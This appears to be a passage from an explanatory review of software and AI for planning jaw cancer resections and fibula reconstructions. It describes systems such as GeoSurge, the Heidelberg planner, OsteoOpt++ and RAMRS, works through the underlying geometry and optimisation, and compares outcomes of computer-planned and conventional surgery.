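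Automated outlines add their own errors. Steybe and colleagues trained software on 30 CT scans to outline cancer in the jaw and tested it on 20 others. It scored 0.97 for the healthy jaw but only 0.55 for the cancer, which it missed completely in two patients. In 16 of the other 18, it underestimated the length of invaded bone. The average shortfall across those 18 patients was 9.2 mm. If that error were split equally between the two ends, a planned margin of 10 mm would be about 5.4 mm at each end, and less wherever the cancer had spread beyond what experts could see on CT. Steybe and colleagues present the outline as a starting point for an expert, not as a way to set the cuts.

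Soft tissue also moves. A surgeon operating on a tongue pulls it forward with a stitch, so the tumour is no longer where it was on the scan, and the tissue shifts again as the surgeon cuts. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, a 2026 paper on kidney surgery, describes a network, trained on simulated operations, that estimates where the tumour has moved as a robot cuts. The paper reports an average error of 2.1 mm at the tumour's centre, but the kidneys were gel models, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a living tongue.

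Muscle and the lining of the mouth contract after removal, and preserving the specimen for the laboratory can shrink it further. A soft-tissue margin that measured 10 mm in the patient can therefore measure much less under the microscope. Software that learned its margins from pathology reports would plan cuts too close to the tumour unless it corrected for this shrinkage.

The last difficulty is that wider margins remove more healthy tissue. For a spherical tumour 20 mm across, deep in the tongue, a 5 mm margin all round removes about 10 cubic centimetres of healthy tissue, and a 10 mm margin removes about 29. *Simulations of the consequences of tongue surgery on tongue mobility* (2007) modelled the removal of half the tongue, the operation then recommended for a tumour of up to 2 cm, with margins of at least 1 cm. The simulated cut removed most of the genioglossus, a large muscle that pushes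 the tongue forward, on one side, and the researchers expected the remaining tongue to move very unevenly.

Patients differ in which losses they can accept. *Transoral robotic reconstruction of a posterior palatal defect* describes a woman whose palate tumour was not clearly visible on CT. Her surgeons left a safety margin when they removed it, but the closest margin was under 1 mm. Because she was young, they advised a second operation with a margin of at least 1 cm, which removed part of her hard palate and a molar. She and her surgeons chose to repair the gap with tissue from her upper arm, partly because she relied on her forearm for work. Someone older, or a professional singer, might have weighed the second operation differently. A program could include such preferences as weights in its formula, but the patient and surgeon would still have to choose them.

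### Software that proposes the cut itself

Seven searches of the preprint server arXiv and the open-access papers in PubMed found no software that proposes its own bone cuts or soft-tissue margins for head and neck patients. The searches did not cover subscription journals or companies' unpublished work. Loperfido and colleagues' review, which covers papers up to February 2023, has a similar gap. Of its 12 studies, seven are about predicting or detecting positive margins, four are about complications, and one is about predicting which patients will need their voice box removed after radiotherapy.

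Existing planning programs leave people to decide where to cut. In the jaw-planning software described in *A User-Friendly Software for Automated Knowledge-Based Virtual Surgical Planning in Mandibular Reconstruction* (Hagen, Freudlsperger and colleagues, 2025), the user places the resection cuts before the program plans the repair. The expert consensus *Patient-Specific Solutions for Cranial, Midface, and Mandible Reconstruction Following Ablative Surgery* makes the planning surgeon responsible for the margins and notes that standard planning software is mainly for bone.

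Automated planning of the cut is further ahead in liver surgery. *GeoSurge* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from another program's outlines of the liver, its tumours and its main veins. It generates many possible cutting surfaces, some based on the liver's anatomy and others curved around the tumours, and adjusts them towards a 5 mm clearance. It discards any surface that would leave too much tumour or too little liver. A language model then picks one from a shortlist of up to 16, and a separate program recalculates what that cut would remove. The surgeon can ask for a change or reshape the surface by hand.

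Deng and colleagues tested GeoSurge on scans from 68 patients at a hospital that had supplied no training data. Its proposals met all four requirements (a valid surface, enough tumour removed, an adequate margin and enough liver left) in 99% of cases, compared with 1% for an nnU-Net trained to reproduce past resections. The choice among the cuts that remained after unsafe ones were discarded mattered a great deal. Other language models choosing from the same cuts met the requirements in at most 56% of cases. A simple formula that chose by measurements reached 96%, so choosing well did not require a language model.

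The proposals overlapped only moderately with what the surgeons had removed, with a Dice score of 0.53. Two surgeons might reasonably remove different parts of the same liver, so this does not show that the proposals were wrong. However, a plan could meet the requirements and still be wrong, and Deng and colleagues did not ask clinicians to judge the plans. Adapting the method to the mouth would also mean replacing one of its most useful rules, which is based on the volume of liver a patient needs to survive, because no equivalent volume of tongue guarantees clear speech.

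Another approach is to find the tumour's edge during the operation instead of on a scan. *TumorMap* (2025) describes a robot that uses two lasers to map a tumour and a third to cut it out, with no human intervention. The researchers tested it on mice with bone and soft-tissue cancers and report that the cutting laser was accurate to less than a millimetre, though this accuracy helps only if the map includes all the cancer.

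### Changing the plan during surgery

Surgeons already revise their plans in the operating room. They send pieces of soft tissue for frozen section, the quick check described earlier, and cut further if the pathologist finds cancer. Loperfido and colleagues warn that these pieces are often small or fragmented and may not represent the whole margin. The surgeon may also cut further in the wrong place, because it is hard to match a spot on the removed specimen to its place in the wound.

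Software could help with that matching. *Artificial Intelligence in Head and Neck Surgical Oncology* describes a method that models both the surface of the tongue before surgery and the cavity left afterwards. In tongue specimens, it reduced the average error in finding the matching spot from 9.8 mm to 4.8 mm, which is still about as large as a clear margin. *Virtual tumor mapping and margin control with 3-D planning and navigation* (Steybe, Voss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler aid, a navigation system that records where the surgeon took each sample.

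Hyperspectral imaging could speed up the margin check. The camera records how tissue reflects many narrow bands of light, and software learns which patterns indicate cancer. *Real-Time Intraoperative Decision-Making in Head and Neck Tumor Surgery* (Pertzborn, 2025) reports a test on removed tumour samples. The team froze each sample, imaged it from several sides, then sliced and stained it so that pathologists could mark the cancer. The software correctly classified 98% of points overall and found 93% of those containing cancer. The 93% is more informative, because overall accuracy can look high when most of the tissue is healthy. The location of the missed 7% also matters, because even a thin strip of cancer at the cut edge could leave the margin positive. Tissue inside a patient is warm, wet and bleeding, unlike the frozen samples, so accuracy may differ during surgery.

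A late change is easier to make in soft tissue than in bone. If Mrs Novak's surgeon finds cancer in the cheek beside the jaw, the surgeon can remove more of the cheek and close the wound with a larger piece of skin from the leg. But if the surgeon removes even 5 mm more bone than planned, the fibula pieces, their cutting guide and the custom plate no longer match the gap in the jaw. *Surgical Margins After Computer-Assisted Mandibular Reconstruction* reports that surgeons had to enlarge the planned resection during one of the 26 operations.

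## How does software plan the rebuilding of the jaw?

Once a surgeon has chosen where to cut the jaw, software can propose how to fill the gap, sometimes within seconds. Much of this work is geometry, such as measuring how closely a set of bone pieces follows the shape of the original jaw. Predicting which of several well-fitting plans will lead to the best healing is much harder.

### Fitting a straight bone into a curved gap

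Cutting the fibula into more pieces lets the surgeon follow the curve of the jaw more closely, but every extra cut puts the blood supply at risk. Much of a piece's blood arrives through the membrane that covers the bone, and a very short piece may not get enough to survive. Strackee, Kroon and colleagues, in *Modeling a fibula transplant in mandibular reconstructions*, therefore prefer as few cuts as possible, which also shortens the operation.

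A program needs this kind of advice as numbers. *Interactive Pipeline for Mandible Reconstruction Surgery Planning using Fibula Free Flap* (Leclerc, Jansen Van Rensburg and colleagues, 2025) describes planning software from Montpellier that applies four limits. It leaves at least 6 cm of fibula at the ankle end to keep the ankle stable, and it makes every piece longer than 2.5 cm. It leaves 1 mm between neighbouring pieces so that the saw can pass without kinking the blood vessels. It also avoids rotating one piece against the next, which would twist the attached vessels. The automatic plans met all four limits in nine test cases. The surgeon can override any limit in an unusual case.

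The plan also has to allow for false teeth. Dentists can anchor these in the fibula with implants, but *Development of an Automatic Computer Program to Determine the Optimal Dental Implant* warns that badly placed pieces of bone can make this difficult or impossible. In *Double osseous flaps for simultaneous midfacial and mandible reconstruction*, Tel, Bagatto and colleagues (2023) designed the false teeth for three patients on a computer first, then placed the fibula at a height that could support them, with its blood vessels on the tongue side. Leclerc and colleagues note that a patient who wants implants may need the fibula placed higher, while an older patient may do better with a lower, sturdier position.

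### Turning a curve into pieces

Software can choose the pieces with the Ramer-Douglas-Peucker rule, which mapmakers use to simplify lines. The user sets a tolerance, the largest distance allowed between the curve and the straight pieces that replace it. The program draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve and finds the point on the curve farthest from that line. If that distance is within the tolerance, one piece is enough. Otherwise, the program puts a joint at that point and repeats the process on each side of the joint.

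The distance of a point (x, y) from a line of length L that runs from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) is

d = |(x₂ − x₁)(y − y₁) − (y₂ − y₁)(x − x₁)| / L

Suppose the gap in Mrs Novak's jaw is 72 mm across. Seen from above, the old jaw passed through five points, measured in millimetres: A (0, 0), B (18, 10), C (36, 15), D (54, 11) and E (72, 0). The tolerance is 5 mm.

The first line runs from A to E. Point C is farthest from it, at 15 mm, so the program puts a joint there. The line from A to C is 39 mm long, and B lies |36 × 10 − 15 × 18| / 39 = 2.3 mm from it. The line from C to E is also 39 mm long, and D lies 3.2 mm from it. Both distances are within the tolerance, so the program stops at two pieces. They meet at a bend of about 45 degrees, and the surgeon would cut each joining end about 22.5 degrees off square, like the corner of a picture frame.

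Changing the tolerance changes the plan:

| Tolerance | Pieces | Lengths | Largest distance from the old jaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 1 | 72 mm | 15 mm |
| 5 mm | 2 | 39 and 39 mm | 3.2 mm |
| 3 mm | 3 | 39, 18 and 21 mm | 2.3 mm |

The three-piece plan follows the jaw more closely than the two-piece plan by less than 1 mm, but two of its pieces are shorter than the 2.5 cm minimum. The rule is based only on shape, so a program that uses it has to check the lengths separately.

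*Predicting the Number of Fibular Segments to Reconstruct Mandibular Defects* (2020) applied the rule to scans of 48 jaws with 720 simulated gaps. Six pieces gave the best match for a whole jaw in all 48. For smaller gaps, the number of pieces varied widely within the standard categories that surgeons use to describe jaw defects, so a program can't determine the number from the category alone.

With the Montpellier software, the surgeon chooses the number of pieces. The program spaces the joints evenly along the gap, then moves each one towards the place where the jaw bends most, as long as no piece becomes too short. Finally, it adjusts the cuts slightly to increase contact between neighbouring pieces.

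A plan can reasonably aim for symmetry as well as a match to the patient's original jaw, but these goals conflict when the original jaw was uneven. *Automated Planning with Multivariate Shape Descriptors for Fibular Transfer in Mandibular Reconstruction* (Nakao, Aso and colleagues, 2017) presents a formula that penalises both departures from the original jaw and differences between the left and right sides. Nakao and colleagues compared the program's plans with 120 that they had reproduced with surgeons from past scans, and report that the program agreed with the surgeons' decisions. But the surgeons sometimes chose different numbers of pieces, or different joints, for similar gaps. Nakao and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which choice gives the better jaw, so agreement with surgeons is a weak test of whether a plan is the best one.

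### The Heidelberg system: surgical rules in software

Hagen and colleagues at Heidelberg University instead wrote surgeons' knowledge of jaw repair into about 7,500 lines of code. The code lists the possible ways to bridge each kind of gap, which differ in the number of pieces, the leg they come from, the side of the neck where the surgeon will connect the blood vessels, and the direction of any attached skin. It also contains rules for placing the pieces so that the jaw works and looks right.

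The rules refer to features such as the angle of the jaw, so the program has to find them in each patient. It does this with a standard three-dimensional jaw model with 14 landmarks. The user marks the same landmarks on the patient's scan, skipping any that the tumour has destroyed, and the program stretches the model to fit. It needs at least six landmarks to do this. If only one side is damaged, the user can work from a mirror image of the healthy side.

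The surgeon then places one or two flat cuts around the tumour. The program centres each cut on the jaw and turns it square to the bone, and the surgeon can move or tilt it. The surgeon picks which kinds of repair to consider, sets the height of the fibula, and can change how much weight the program gives to function and appearance. The program calculates a proposal for each kind of repair. This took an average of 15 seconds, and at most 50 seconds, on an ordinary laptop. The surgeon compares the proposals, picks one and adjusts it.

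Hagen and colleagues tested the system on 21 past tumour cases from their own hospital. Three surgeons each planned seven different cases and rated how suitable the proposals were. The average rating was 4.7 out of 5, with 15 cases scoring 5 and six scoring 4. The surgeons still made manual changes in 15 cases, so they must have changed at least nine proposals that they had scored 5.

In some of these changes, the surgeons revised their own choices. They moved the tumour cuts in three cases after seeing the proposed repair, and in three they changed the height they had set for the fibula. Other changes corrected the program's work. In five cases, the surgeons lowered the fibula at the angle of the jaw so that it would run level with the bite and suit dental implants. In two, they corrected pieces near the front that they considered too short to survive. In one, the new jaw joint overlapped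 the skull. A surgeon who saw this error could fix it quickly, but it would be serious if nobody noticed it, and readers can't tell from the average score of 4.7 that it occurred.

The surgeons spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. A technical specialist spent another 5.4 minutes placing the landmarks, and neither time includes outlining the bones. This may not be much faster than planning with existing software. In *Training of Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery Residents in Virtual Surgical Planning*, trainees using a commercial package needed about 14 minutes per plan to place the tumour cuts and arrange the fibula. They spent another 77 minutes designing the cutting guides, a step the Heidelberg test left out.

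No two surgeons planned the same case, so the test can't show how often surgeons would disagree about a proposal. One surgeon averaged 16 minutes per case and another 9, but the difference could be due to the surgeons or to their cases. The surgeons came from the clinic whose knowledge had shaped the rules, and Hagen and colleagues recognise this as a possible bias. Surgeons elsewhere might object to the rules themselves. Nobody operated from the plans, so the ratings measure only clinical acceptability.

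### OsteoOpt++: testing plans on a simulated jaw

A jaw rebuilt to match the old one closely can still heal badly. The fibula has to grow together with the jaw at each end, and in some groups of patients up to 37% have junctions that fail to join fully. *Towards patient-specific optimization for mandibular reconstruction planning based on predicted bone-union propensity* (Aftabi, Lloyd and colleagues, 2026) describes OsteoOpt++, a program from the University of British Columbia that searches for plans that make healing more likely.

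The program builds a moving model of the patient's jaw, including the joints and chewing muscles, from a CT scan. It estimates the strength of the main chewing muscles from their thickness on the scan. The surgeon sets the position of the tumour cuts, and the program divides the gap into pieces using the Ramer-Douglas-Peucker algorithm. It then adds a titanium plate and simulates one chew of about 0.6 seconds on the side of the mouth opposite the repair.

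Living bone tends to grow where it carries load and to waste away where it does not. OsteoOpt++ therefore divides the end of the fibula into small blocks and calculates how much energy each block stores as it deforms during the chew. If a block stores more than about 0.04 millijoules per gram, the program counts it as likely to form new bone. The share of blocks above this threshold, averaged over the chew, is the predicted contact at that junction.

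A one-piece repair has two junctions, with predicted contact L on the left and R on the right. The program gives the plan the score

F = ½(L + R) − ½|L − R|

The second term penalises a plan with one good junction and one poor one. If L is 40% and R is 30%, F is 35 − 5, or 30%. F is always the lower of the two figures, which makes sense because one failed junction is enough to cause trouble. Another version of the score also penalises plans that load the bone beyond its estimated strength.

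The program can adjust up to six variables. Four are angles, because each of the two cuts through the jaw can tilt in two directions. The fifth is the height of the fibula, and the sixth, used only in two-piece repairs, is the position of the joint between the pieces. The program considers only plans that protect tooth roots and muscles, leave 10 to 25 mm below the upper teeth for implants, and keep each piece of a two-piece repair at least 20 mm long.

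Tilting a cut can also reduce the resection margin. Some of the tests allowed tilts of up to 25 degrees. If the jaw is 30 mm tall and the cut tilts that far about its centre, one edge of the cut moves about 7 mm closer to the tumour. A surgeon using such a program would have to check the margin again after the search.

### How the search works

Each simulation takes about six minutes. A one-piece repair has five variables, and testing every combination of ten settings per variable would take 100,000 simulations, or more than a year of computing. OsteoOpt++ instead uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a good answer with few trials.

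The program starts by simulating 25 plans spread widely across the allowed range. It then fits a statistical model to their scores. For any untried plan, the model gives a predicted score, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. The uncertainty is small for plans that resemble ones already simulated and large for unfamiliar ones. The program uses both numbers to calculate how much each untried plan would improve on the best score so far, on average:

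expected improvement = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − best) / σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z.

Suppose the best score so far is 20%. The model predicts 21% for one untried plan, with an uncertainty of 1 point, and 18% for another, with an uncertainty of 8 points. The expected improvement is about 1.1 points for the first plan and 2.3 for the second. The program therefore simulates the second plan, even though its predicted score is lower, because it has a fair chance of scoring much higher.

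After each simulation, the program adds the result to the model and chooses the next plan to simulate. It does this 50 times. Including the 25 starting plans, the search takes about seven and a half hours if the simulations run one after another. In one example, the best score stopped improving after about 35 simulations.

### What the OsteoOpt++ results mean

Aftabi and colleagues first tested three gaps in a generic jaw. Compared with a plan based on common surgical practice, the search raised predicted contact by up to 29 percentage points. They then tested three real patients, using scans taken five days after surgery to work out the repair each surgeon had made. Predicted contact rose by up to 26 points. The table shows the score F for these patients, in per cent.

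| Part of the jaw | Surgeon's repair | Average of the 25 starting plans | Optimised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 10.3 | 9.5 | 28.6 |
| Chin | 16.5 | 14.6 | 42.7 |
| Side and back | 3.2 | 7.5 | 22.6 |

The surgeons' repairs scored about the same as the starting plans, which the program had chosen without regard to quality. Aftabi and colleagues take the gap between the surgeons' and the optimised scores as a sign that current planning could be improved. It could also mean that the score omits things the surgeons were trying to achieve. The optimised plans were bound to score well, because the program was maximising that score. The study was retrospective, so no patient had an operation based on an optimised plan.

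Predicted contact between the bones is a sensible proxy for healing, because clinical studies have linked better contact to better union. But the score leaves out the blood supply, inflammation and the patient's general health. Even a perfectly fitted piece of fibula will die if its artery clots. Radiation can also affect healing, and Mrs Novak is due to have radiotherapy.

To check the stand-in, Aftabi and colleagues used scans of four patients taken five days and one year after surgery. They used the early scan to predict where bone would form, then compared the prediction with the dense bone visible in the later scan. The Dice scores ranged from 70.1% to 84.9%, and the centres of the predicted and actual areas were 0.24 to 1.82 mm apart.

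This evidence is limited because the researchers set the size of the predicted area to match the amount of bone that had formed, so the comparison tests whether the model can predict where bone will grow, but not how much. Some overlap would also occur by chance. If dense bone covered 70% of a junction, a randomly placed prediction of the same size would score about 70% on average. All four patients had the repair their surgeon chose, so the scans cannot show whether an optimised plan would have healed better.

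### Estimating a missing shape

Most of these methods require the shape of the jaw before the disease. This shape is easy to determine if the tumour has left the outline of the bone intact, as is common with small gum cancers. But some tumours swell or destroy the jaw, and some patients have already lost part of it. Leclerc and colleagues' program does not work if the remaining parts have shifted.

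A mirror image of the healthy side can fill a gap on the other side, but it's no help when the gap crosses the chin or both sides are damaged. A statistical shape model can estimate the missing part from other people's jaws. Its developers mark matching points on many healthy jaws, then calculate the average position of each point and the main ways in which jaws differ. One pattern might make the whole jaw wider, and another might make the chin more prominent. Any jaw is then approximately

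shape = average + b₁ × pattern 1 + b₂ × pattern 2 + …

The numbers b₁, b₂ and so on measure how strongly each pattern appears in a particular person. The program finds the values that best fit the patient's remaining bone, then uses them to estimate the missing part. If the remaining bone is wider than average, for example, the estimate will be wider too. The less bone remains, the more the result depends on the average jaw rather than on the patient.

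Tel and colleagues have already used this method in operations. Their three patients each needed repairs to the upper and lower jaws at the same time. For two of them, the team chose a similar jaw from a library, adapted it with a shape model, and used the result to set the contour of a custom implant that supported the fibula. For the third, they used a mirror image. A study of three patients without a comparison group can show that the method is practical, but not that it gives better results than a surgeon's own judgement.

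A generative network, which is trained to produce new images or shapes, can learn to fill the gap without a fixed list of patterns. Developers can take scans of healthy jaws, delete part of each jaw and train the network to restore it. The original scan serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to draw one. *Segmenting beyond the imaging data* describes a related use of AI, which creates a realistic toothless version of the patient's jaw for planning. This is useful because the transplanted bone has to replace the jawbone but not the teeth.

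These methods estimate the original shape of the patient's jaw. The surgeon still has to decide how closely to copy it, given the limits on the fibula pieces and the position of any implants.

### Why software cannot simply learn from past plans

Hospitals hold the scans, plans and results of many jaw repairs, but it is difficult to train a network to find the best plan from them because each patient's record shows the result of only one plan. If Mrs Novak has a two-piece repair and it heals, nobody will know whether a three-piece repair would have healed too, or given her a better bite. This problem doesn't arise in segmentation, where an expert can outline any scan for the software to learn from.

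Comparing results between patients is misleading when surgeons choose plans for medical reasons. In an invented example, surgeons use two pieces of bone for short gaps, 90% of which heal, and three for long gaps, 75% of which heal. Software trained on these records could rate two pieces as better, even if long gaps heal less well whatever the surgeon does. Developers can correct for gap length if the records include it, but not for reasons the surgeon never wrote down, such as how fragile the patient's blood vessels looked.

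A network could learn to copy surgeons' plans without using the results of the operations. Surgeons might find its plans acceptable, but the network could not distinguish harmful habits from good ones in the plans it copied.

Records are more useful for predicting what will happen after a plan is carried out. In *OsteoFlow*, Aftabi, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative network to predict a patient's CT scan one year after surgery from the scan taken on day five. Their data covered 344 junctions from 120 patients. Around the cut, the network's error was about 20% lower than the next best method's. Its predicted bone had a Dice score of about 95% there, but the unchanged day-five scan scored 86%, because most of the bone had barely moved.

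OsteoFlow needs a scan taken after the operation, when it is too late to change the plan. Researchers could try giving it simulated scans of alternative repairs, but it was trained only on repairs that surgeons chose to make. Its predictions would be least reliable for unusual plans, including some that a program like OsteoOpt++ might produce.

This is why Aftabi and colleagues simulate alternative plans in OsteoOpt++ instead of learning them from records. The simulation can score a repair that no surgeon has tried, but researchers still need patients' results to check the scores. They could compare the two ends of the same repair, which share the patient's age, general health and smoking history. If the end with more predicted contact usually healed better, that would be stronger evidence for the score than a comparison between patients. It would not be conclusive, since the two ends can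 differ in blood supply and radiation dose.

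## Do computer-planned operations turn out better for patients?

Surgeons who plan a jaw reconstruction on a computer spend less time operating, and their patients' bones seem to join more reliably. There is much less evidence on speech and swallowing. These findings come from plans made by people, so they do not show how well an automatically proposed plan would work.

### From the screen to the saw

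Most surgeons carry out a computer plan with printed cutting guides. Probst and colleagues report that manufacturers usually make the guides from polyamide, a type of nylon. The surgeon screws the guide to the bone and runs the saw through a slot or along a raised edge. Some guides also have holes that show where to drill for the screws of a custom plate.

A navigation system guides the surgeon without a template. Cameras track markers on the bone and the instrument, and a screen shows the instrument's position on the scan. The surgeon still has to hold the saw at the right angle.

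Comparing a scan taken after surgery with the plan gives two measures of accuracy for each piece of bone: how far it has turned and how far it has shifted. The shift combines movement in three directions:

shift = √(x² + y² + z²)

Bevini, Vitali and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy Evaluation of an Alternative Approach for a CAD-AM Mandibular Reconstruction*, measured the remaining parts of the jaw this way in ten patients in Bologna. On average, the parts were 2.7 mm and 4.6 degrees from their planned positions. The worst-placed part was 9.8 mm off (3.9 mm too far in, 2.9 mm too far back and 8.5 mm too high). Averaging each direction separately would have hidden such errors, because inward and outward shifts cancelled out to give an average sideways shift of only 0.02 mm.

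The same angular error in a cut leaves a larger gap in a thicker bone. If a fibula is 15 mm thick and the cut is 3 degrees off, a gap of about 0.8 mm opens on one side of the junction.

### RAMRS: a robot that holds the guide

Printed guides can fit poorly on smooth bone, and surgeons may have to push back more soft tissue to put them in place. *Robot-Assisted Osteotomy and Reconstruction with AR Guidance in Maxillofacial Reconstructive Surgery* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes RAMRS, a system that replaces the printed guide with a slot on the end of a robot arm.

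Surgeons plan the cuts in advance. During the operation, they attach a tracking marker to the bone and trace its exposed surface with a probe, which records 300 to 400 points on the fibula. The software finds the best fit between these points and the CT model to locate each planned cut on the real bone. The arm moves the slot into place, and the surgeon saws through it.

RAMRS uses augmented reality for the rebuilding. A camera films the jaw, and a screen overlays the planned repair on the live video. The surgeon moves each piece of fibula until it matches the overlay, then fixes it with a titanium plate.

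Cao and colleagues tested the system on 25 fibulas and 25 jawbones, then on eight cadaver legs and eight cadaver heads. They compared their fibula cuts with other teams' published results. The table adds a result from de Boutray, Cuau and colleagues, who also used a robot to position a cutting guide.

| Method | Tested on | Average angle error | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMRS | Bone specimens | 3.19° | 1.28 mm |
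| RAMRS | Cadavers | 3.08° | 1.47 mm |
| De Boutray and colleagues' robot | Cadaver bone | 1.94° | – |
| Augmented reality without a robot | Cadavers | 5.04° | 1.03 mm |
| Printed guides | Patients | – | 1.30 mm |

The teams used different bones and equipment, so small differences in the table mean little. RAMRS placed its cuts about as accurately as printed guides did in patients. Its main advantage might be that surgeons need to expose less bone, but Cao and colleagues did not compare this with surgery using printed guides. A robot could also move its slot if the surgeon had to remove more bone than planned, whereas a printed guide has a fixed shape. The experiments did not test this adjustment either.

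Errors in the jaw cuts rose from 1.18 mm on bare bone to 1.72 mm in cadavers. Cao and colleagues suggest that the arm pressed on the soft tissue and nudged the bone. In living patients, blood or rinsing fluid can also block the cameras' view of the markers.

### Live guidance without a plan

In May 2026, surgeons in London used AI while operating on Rhys Hibbert, a 48-year-old man whose pituitary tumour threatened his sight. The pituitary is a gland at the base of the brain, close to the nerves for vision. News First's *World's 1st AI-Assisted Brain Surgery, Successful* (2026) reports that the software analysed live video and helped identify nerves and blood vessels, while the surgeons stayed in full control.

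The software gave live guidance rather than planning the surgery. It worked from the video instead of scans taken before the operation, according to Paone (2026), in *UK hospital touts 'first use' of AI to support neurosurgeon*. The charity brainstrust stresses that the AI did not perform the operation.

Unlike a printed guide, live guidance can follow tissue that has moved since the scan. But a camera shows only the exposed surface, and a surgeon has seconds to notice a wrong label, compared with days to check a plan. The software could eventually give broader advice. Danyal Khan, a surgeon who worked on the project, told The National that it could indicate when experts would probably move on to the next stage of an operation.

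The hospital said the operation protected Hibbert's sight, but one case is not enough to tell whether he would have kept it without the software. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026) describes a trial of live AI video analysis in pituitary surgery. Its main aim is to test feasibility, and follow-up runs until January 2029. This may be the trial Hibbert joined, although its listed start date is after his operation.

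### Accurate bone cuts, close soft-tissue margins

A decade of records from Groningen, in the Netherlands, shows the difference between carrying out a plan well and removing a cancer well. Yang, Merema and colleagues (2026), in *Three-Dimensional Surgical Planning in Mandibular Cancer*, studied 111 patients who had computer-planned surgery for mouth cancer involving the jaw. In the 82 patients with suitable scans, the cuts through the jaw were on average 1.63 mm from the plan.

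The bone margin was more than 5 mm in 94% of the 111 patients. In soft tissue, which surgeons cut without a guide, only 25% had a margin that wide, and 28% had less than 1 mm. Larger tumours tended to have closer soft-tissue margins.

In six patients, surgeons left out at least one guide, mostly because the tumour was not the size shown on the MRI scan. Every patient in the study had a computer plan, so the results cannot show how many would have had clear bone margins without one.

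### Comparisons with conventional surgery

The largest comparison here, *Multicenter Comparison of Modern Plating Options* (Bollig, Reddi and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,022 patients who had jaw repairs at US hospitals between 2005 and 2019. To fix the bone, surgeons bent a plate by hand for 650 patients, used a factory-shaped plate for 163, and used a computer plan, cutting guides and a custom plate for the other 209.

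Sabiq and colleagues examined CT scans from 123 patients to see whether their bones had joined (*Evaluating the benefit of virtual surgical planning on bony union rates*, 2024). Giraudi, Gugliotta and colleagues asked 32 patients in Turin about their appearance, speech and swallowing (*Mandibular reconstruction with fibula free flap*, 2026). Al-Sabahi, Jamali and colleagues randomly assigned 22 patients in Cairo to surgery with or without cutting guides (*Aesthetic Reconstruction of Onco-surgical Mandibular Defects Using Free Fibular Flap*, 2022).

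| Outcome | Study | Conventional | Computer-planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average operating time | Bollig and colleagues | 625 min | 498 min |
| Average operating time | Sabiq and colleagues | 382 min | 265 min |
| Average operating time | Al-Sabahi and colleagues | 664 min | 563 min |
| Bone junctions that failed to join | Sabiq and colleagues | 18.7% | 7.3% |
| Patients who had plates or screws removed | Bollig and colleagues | 16.3% | 8.1% |
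| Speech problems, 0 is best | Giraudi and colleagues | 32 | 5.8 |
| Swallowing, 100 is best | Giraudi and colleagues | 44.5 | 44.8 |

The evidence is strongest for operating time. After adjusting for the source of the bone and the length of the gap, Bollig and colleagues estimated that computer planning saved 77 minutes compared with hand-bent plates (95% confidence interval 50 to 104 minutes). Factory-shaped plates used without a personal plan saved 31 minutes, so part of the benefit probably comes from not bending a plate during surgery.

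Earlier studies mostly had similar results. Bollig and colleagues cite four meta-analyses, published between 2019 and 2021, which pooled results from smaller studies. In the one by Tang and colleagues, computer-planned operations were shorter in 14 of 15 studies, by 10 to 173 minutes. No study in the four meta-analyses had more than 70 patients with computer-planned operations, and most were too small to detect a meaningful difference in complications.

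In Cairo, cutting guides also reduced the time the transplanted bone spent without a blood supply, from 172 minutes to 98. With guides, the surgeons shaped the fibula while it was still attached to the blood vessels in the leg, whereas without guides they detached the bone first and shaped it on a table. Much of the reduction therefore came from changing the order of the steps.

The healing results are promising, but Sabiq and colleagues counted healing by junction (326) rather than by patient (123). One patient with poor circulation could have several failed junctions, so the percentages do not give a patient's chance of a fully healed jaw. Junctions in the same patient also tend to succeed or fail together, so the 326 results provide less information than 326 independent results would.

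Results for custom plates are mixed. Bollig and colleagues found lower odds of removal with custom plates, even after adjusting for several risks. Among patients in Groningen who had their jaws rebuilt with bone, 25% of those with custom plates later had a plate become exposed through the skin or the lining of the mouth, compared with 6.5% of those with hand-bent plates. However, the hospital used custom plates for repairs with several pieces of bone and hand-bent plates for simpler repairs. None of the custom plates broke, while 15% of the hand-bent ones did.

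Evidence on daily life comes from few patients. In Turin, all 21 patients with computer-planned repairs rated their appearance as good or excellent, compared with five of the 11 others. The computer-planned group also reported fewer speech problems, but swallowing was almost the same in both groups. In Cairo, patients were also more satisfied with their appearance when surgeons had used guides. In both studies, surgeons used a computer-made model of the jaw to help shape the plate for the control group, so neither study compared computer planning with no computer help.

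### Why the patients may not be comparable

Surgeons may use computer planning more often for patients who can safely wait for the guides. This could cause selection bias, where the groups differ from the start. In Bollig and colleagues' study, 28% of the computer-planned group had a high score for other illnesses, compared with 58% of the hand-bent group. Cancer was the reason for surgery in 70% of the computer-planned group and 85% of the hand-bent group.

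The analysis of plate removal adjusted for smoking, diabetes and radiotherapy, but not for the overall illness score or the year of surgery. Computer planning became more common over time, so patients whose operations were planned by computer may have had fewer years in which a plate could fail.

Researchers can introduce bias when they choose which patients to include. Giraudi and colleagues excluded patients whose transplanted tissue had partly or completely died, because they could not fairly judge its effect on speech or appearance. But if planning changes how often transplants fail, excluding failures hides one of planning's most important effects. In Turin, patients whose operations were planned by computer tended to have larger gaps, which may have put computer planning at a disadvantage.

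Before-and-after comparisons can also make computer planning look worse than it is, because a team's first computer-planned operations may be slow while staff are still learning. They can make it look better than it is if later operations are faster for unrelated reasons. In the US study, the average operation took 713 minutes in 2005–2011 and 553 minutes in 2012–2019. Comparing old conventional cases with new computer-planned ones could wrongly attribute the whole 160-minute difference to computer planning. Bollig and colleagues used only the later period for their 77-minute estimate, which reduces the problem, but improvements made within that period could still affect the result.

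Random assignment deals with selection bias, but the existing trials are small. *Evaluation of computer-assisted mandibular reconstruction with vascularized iliac crest bone graft* (Ayoub, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2014) reports another trial besides the one in Cairo, with 20 patients in Aachen who needed hip bone to rebuild the jaw. Trials of this size can detect a large saving in time but not a modest change in the rate of an uncommon complication.

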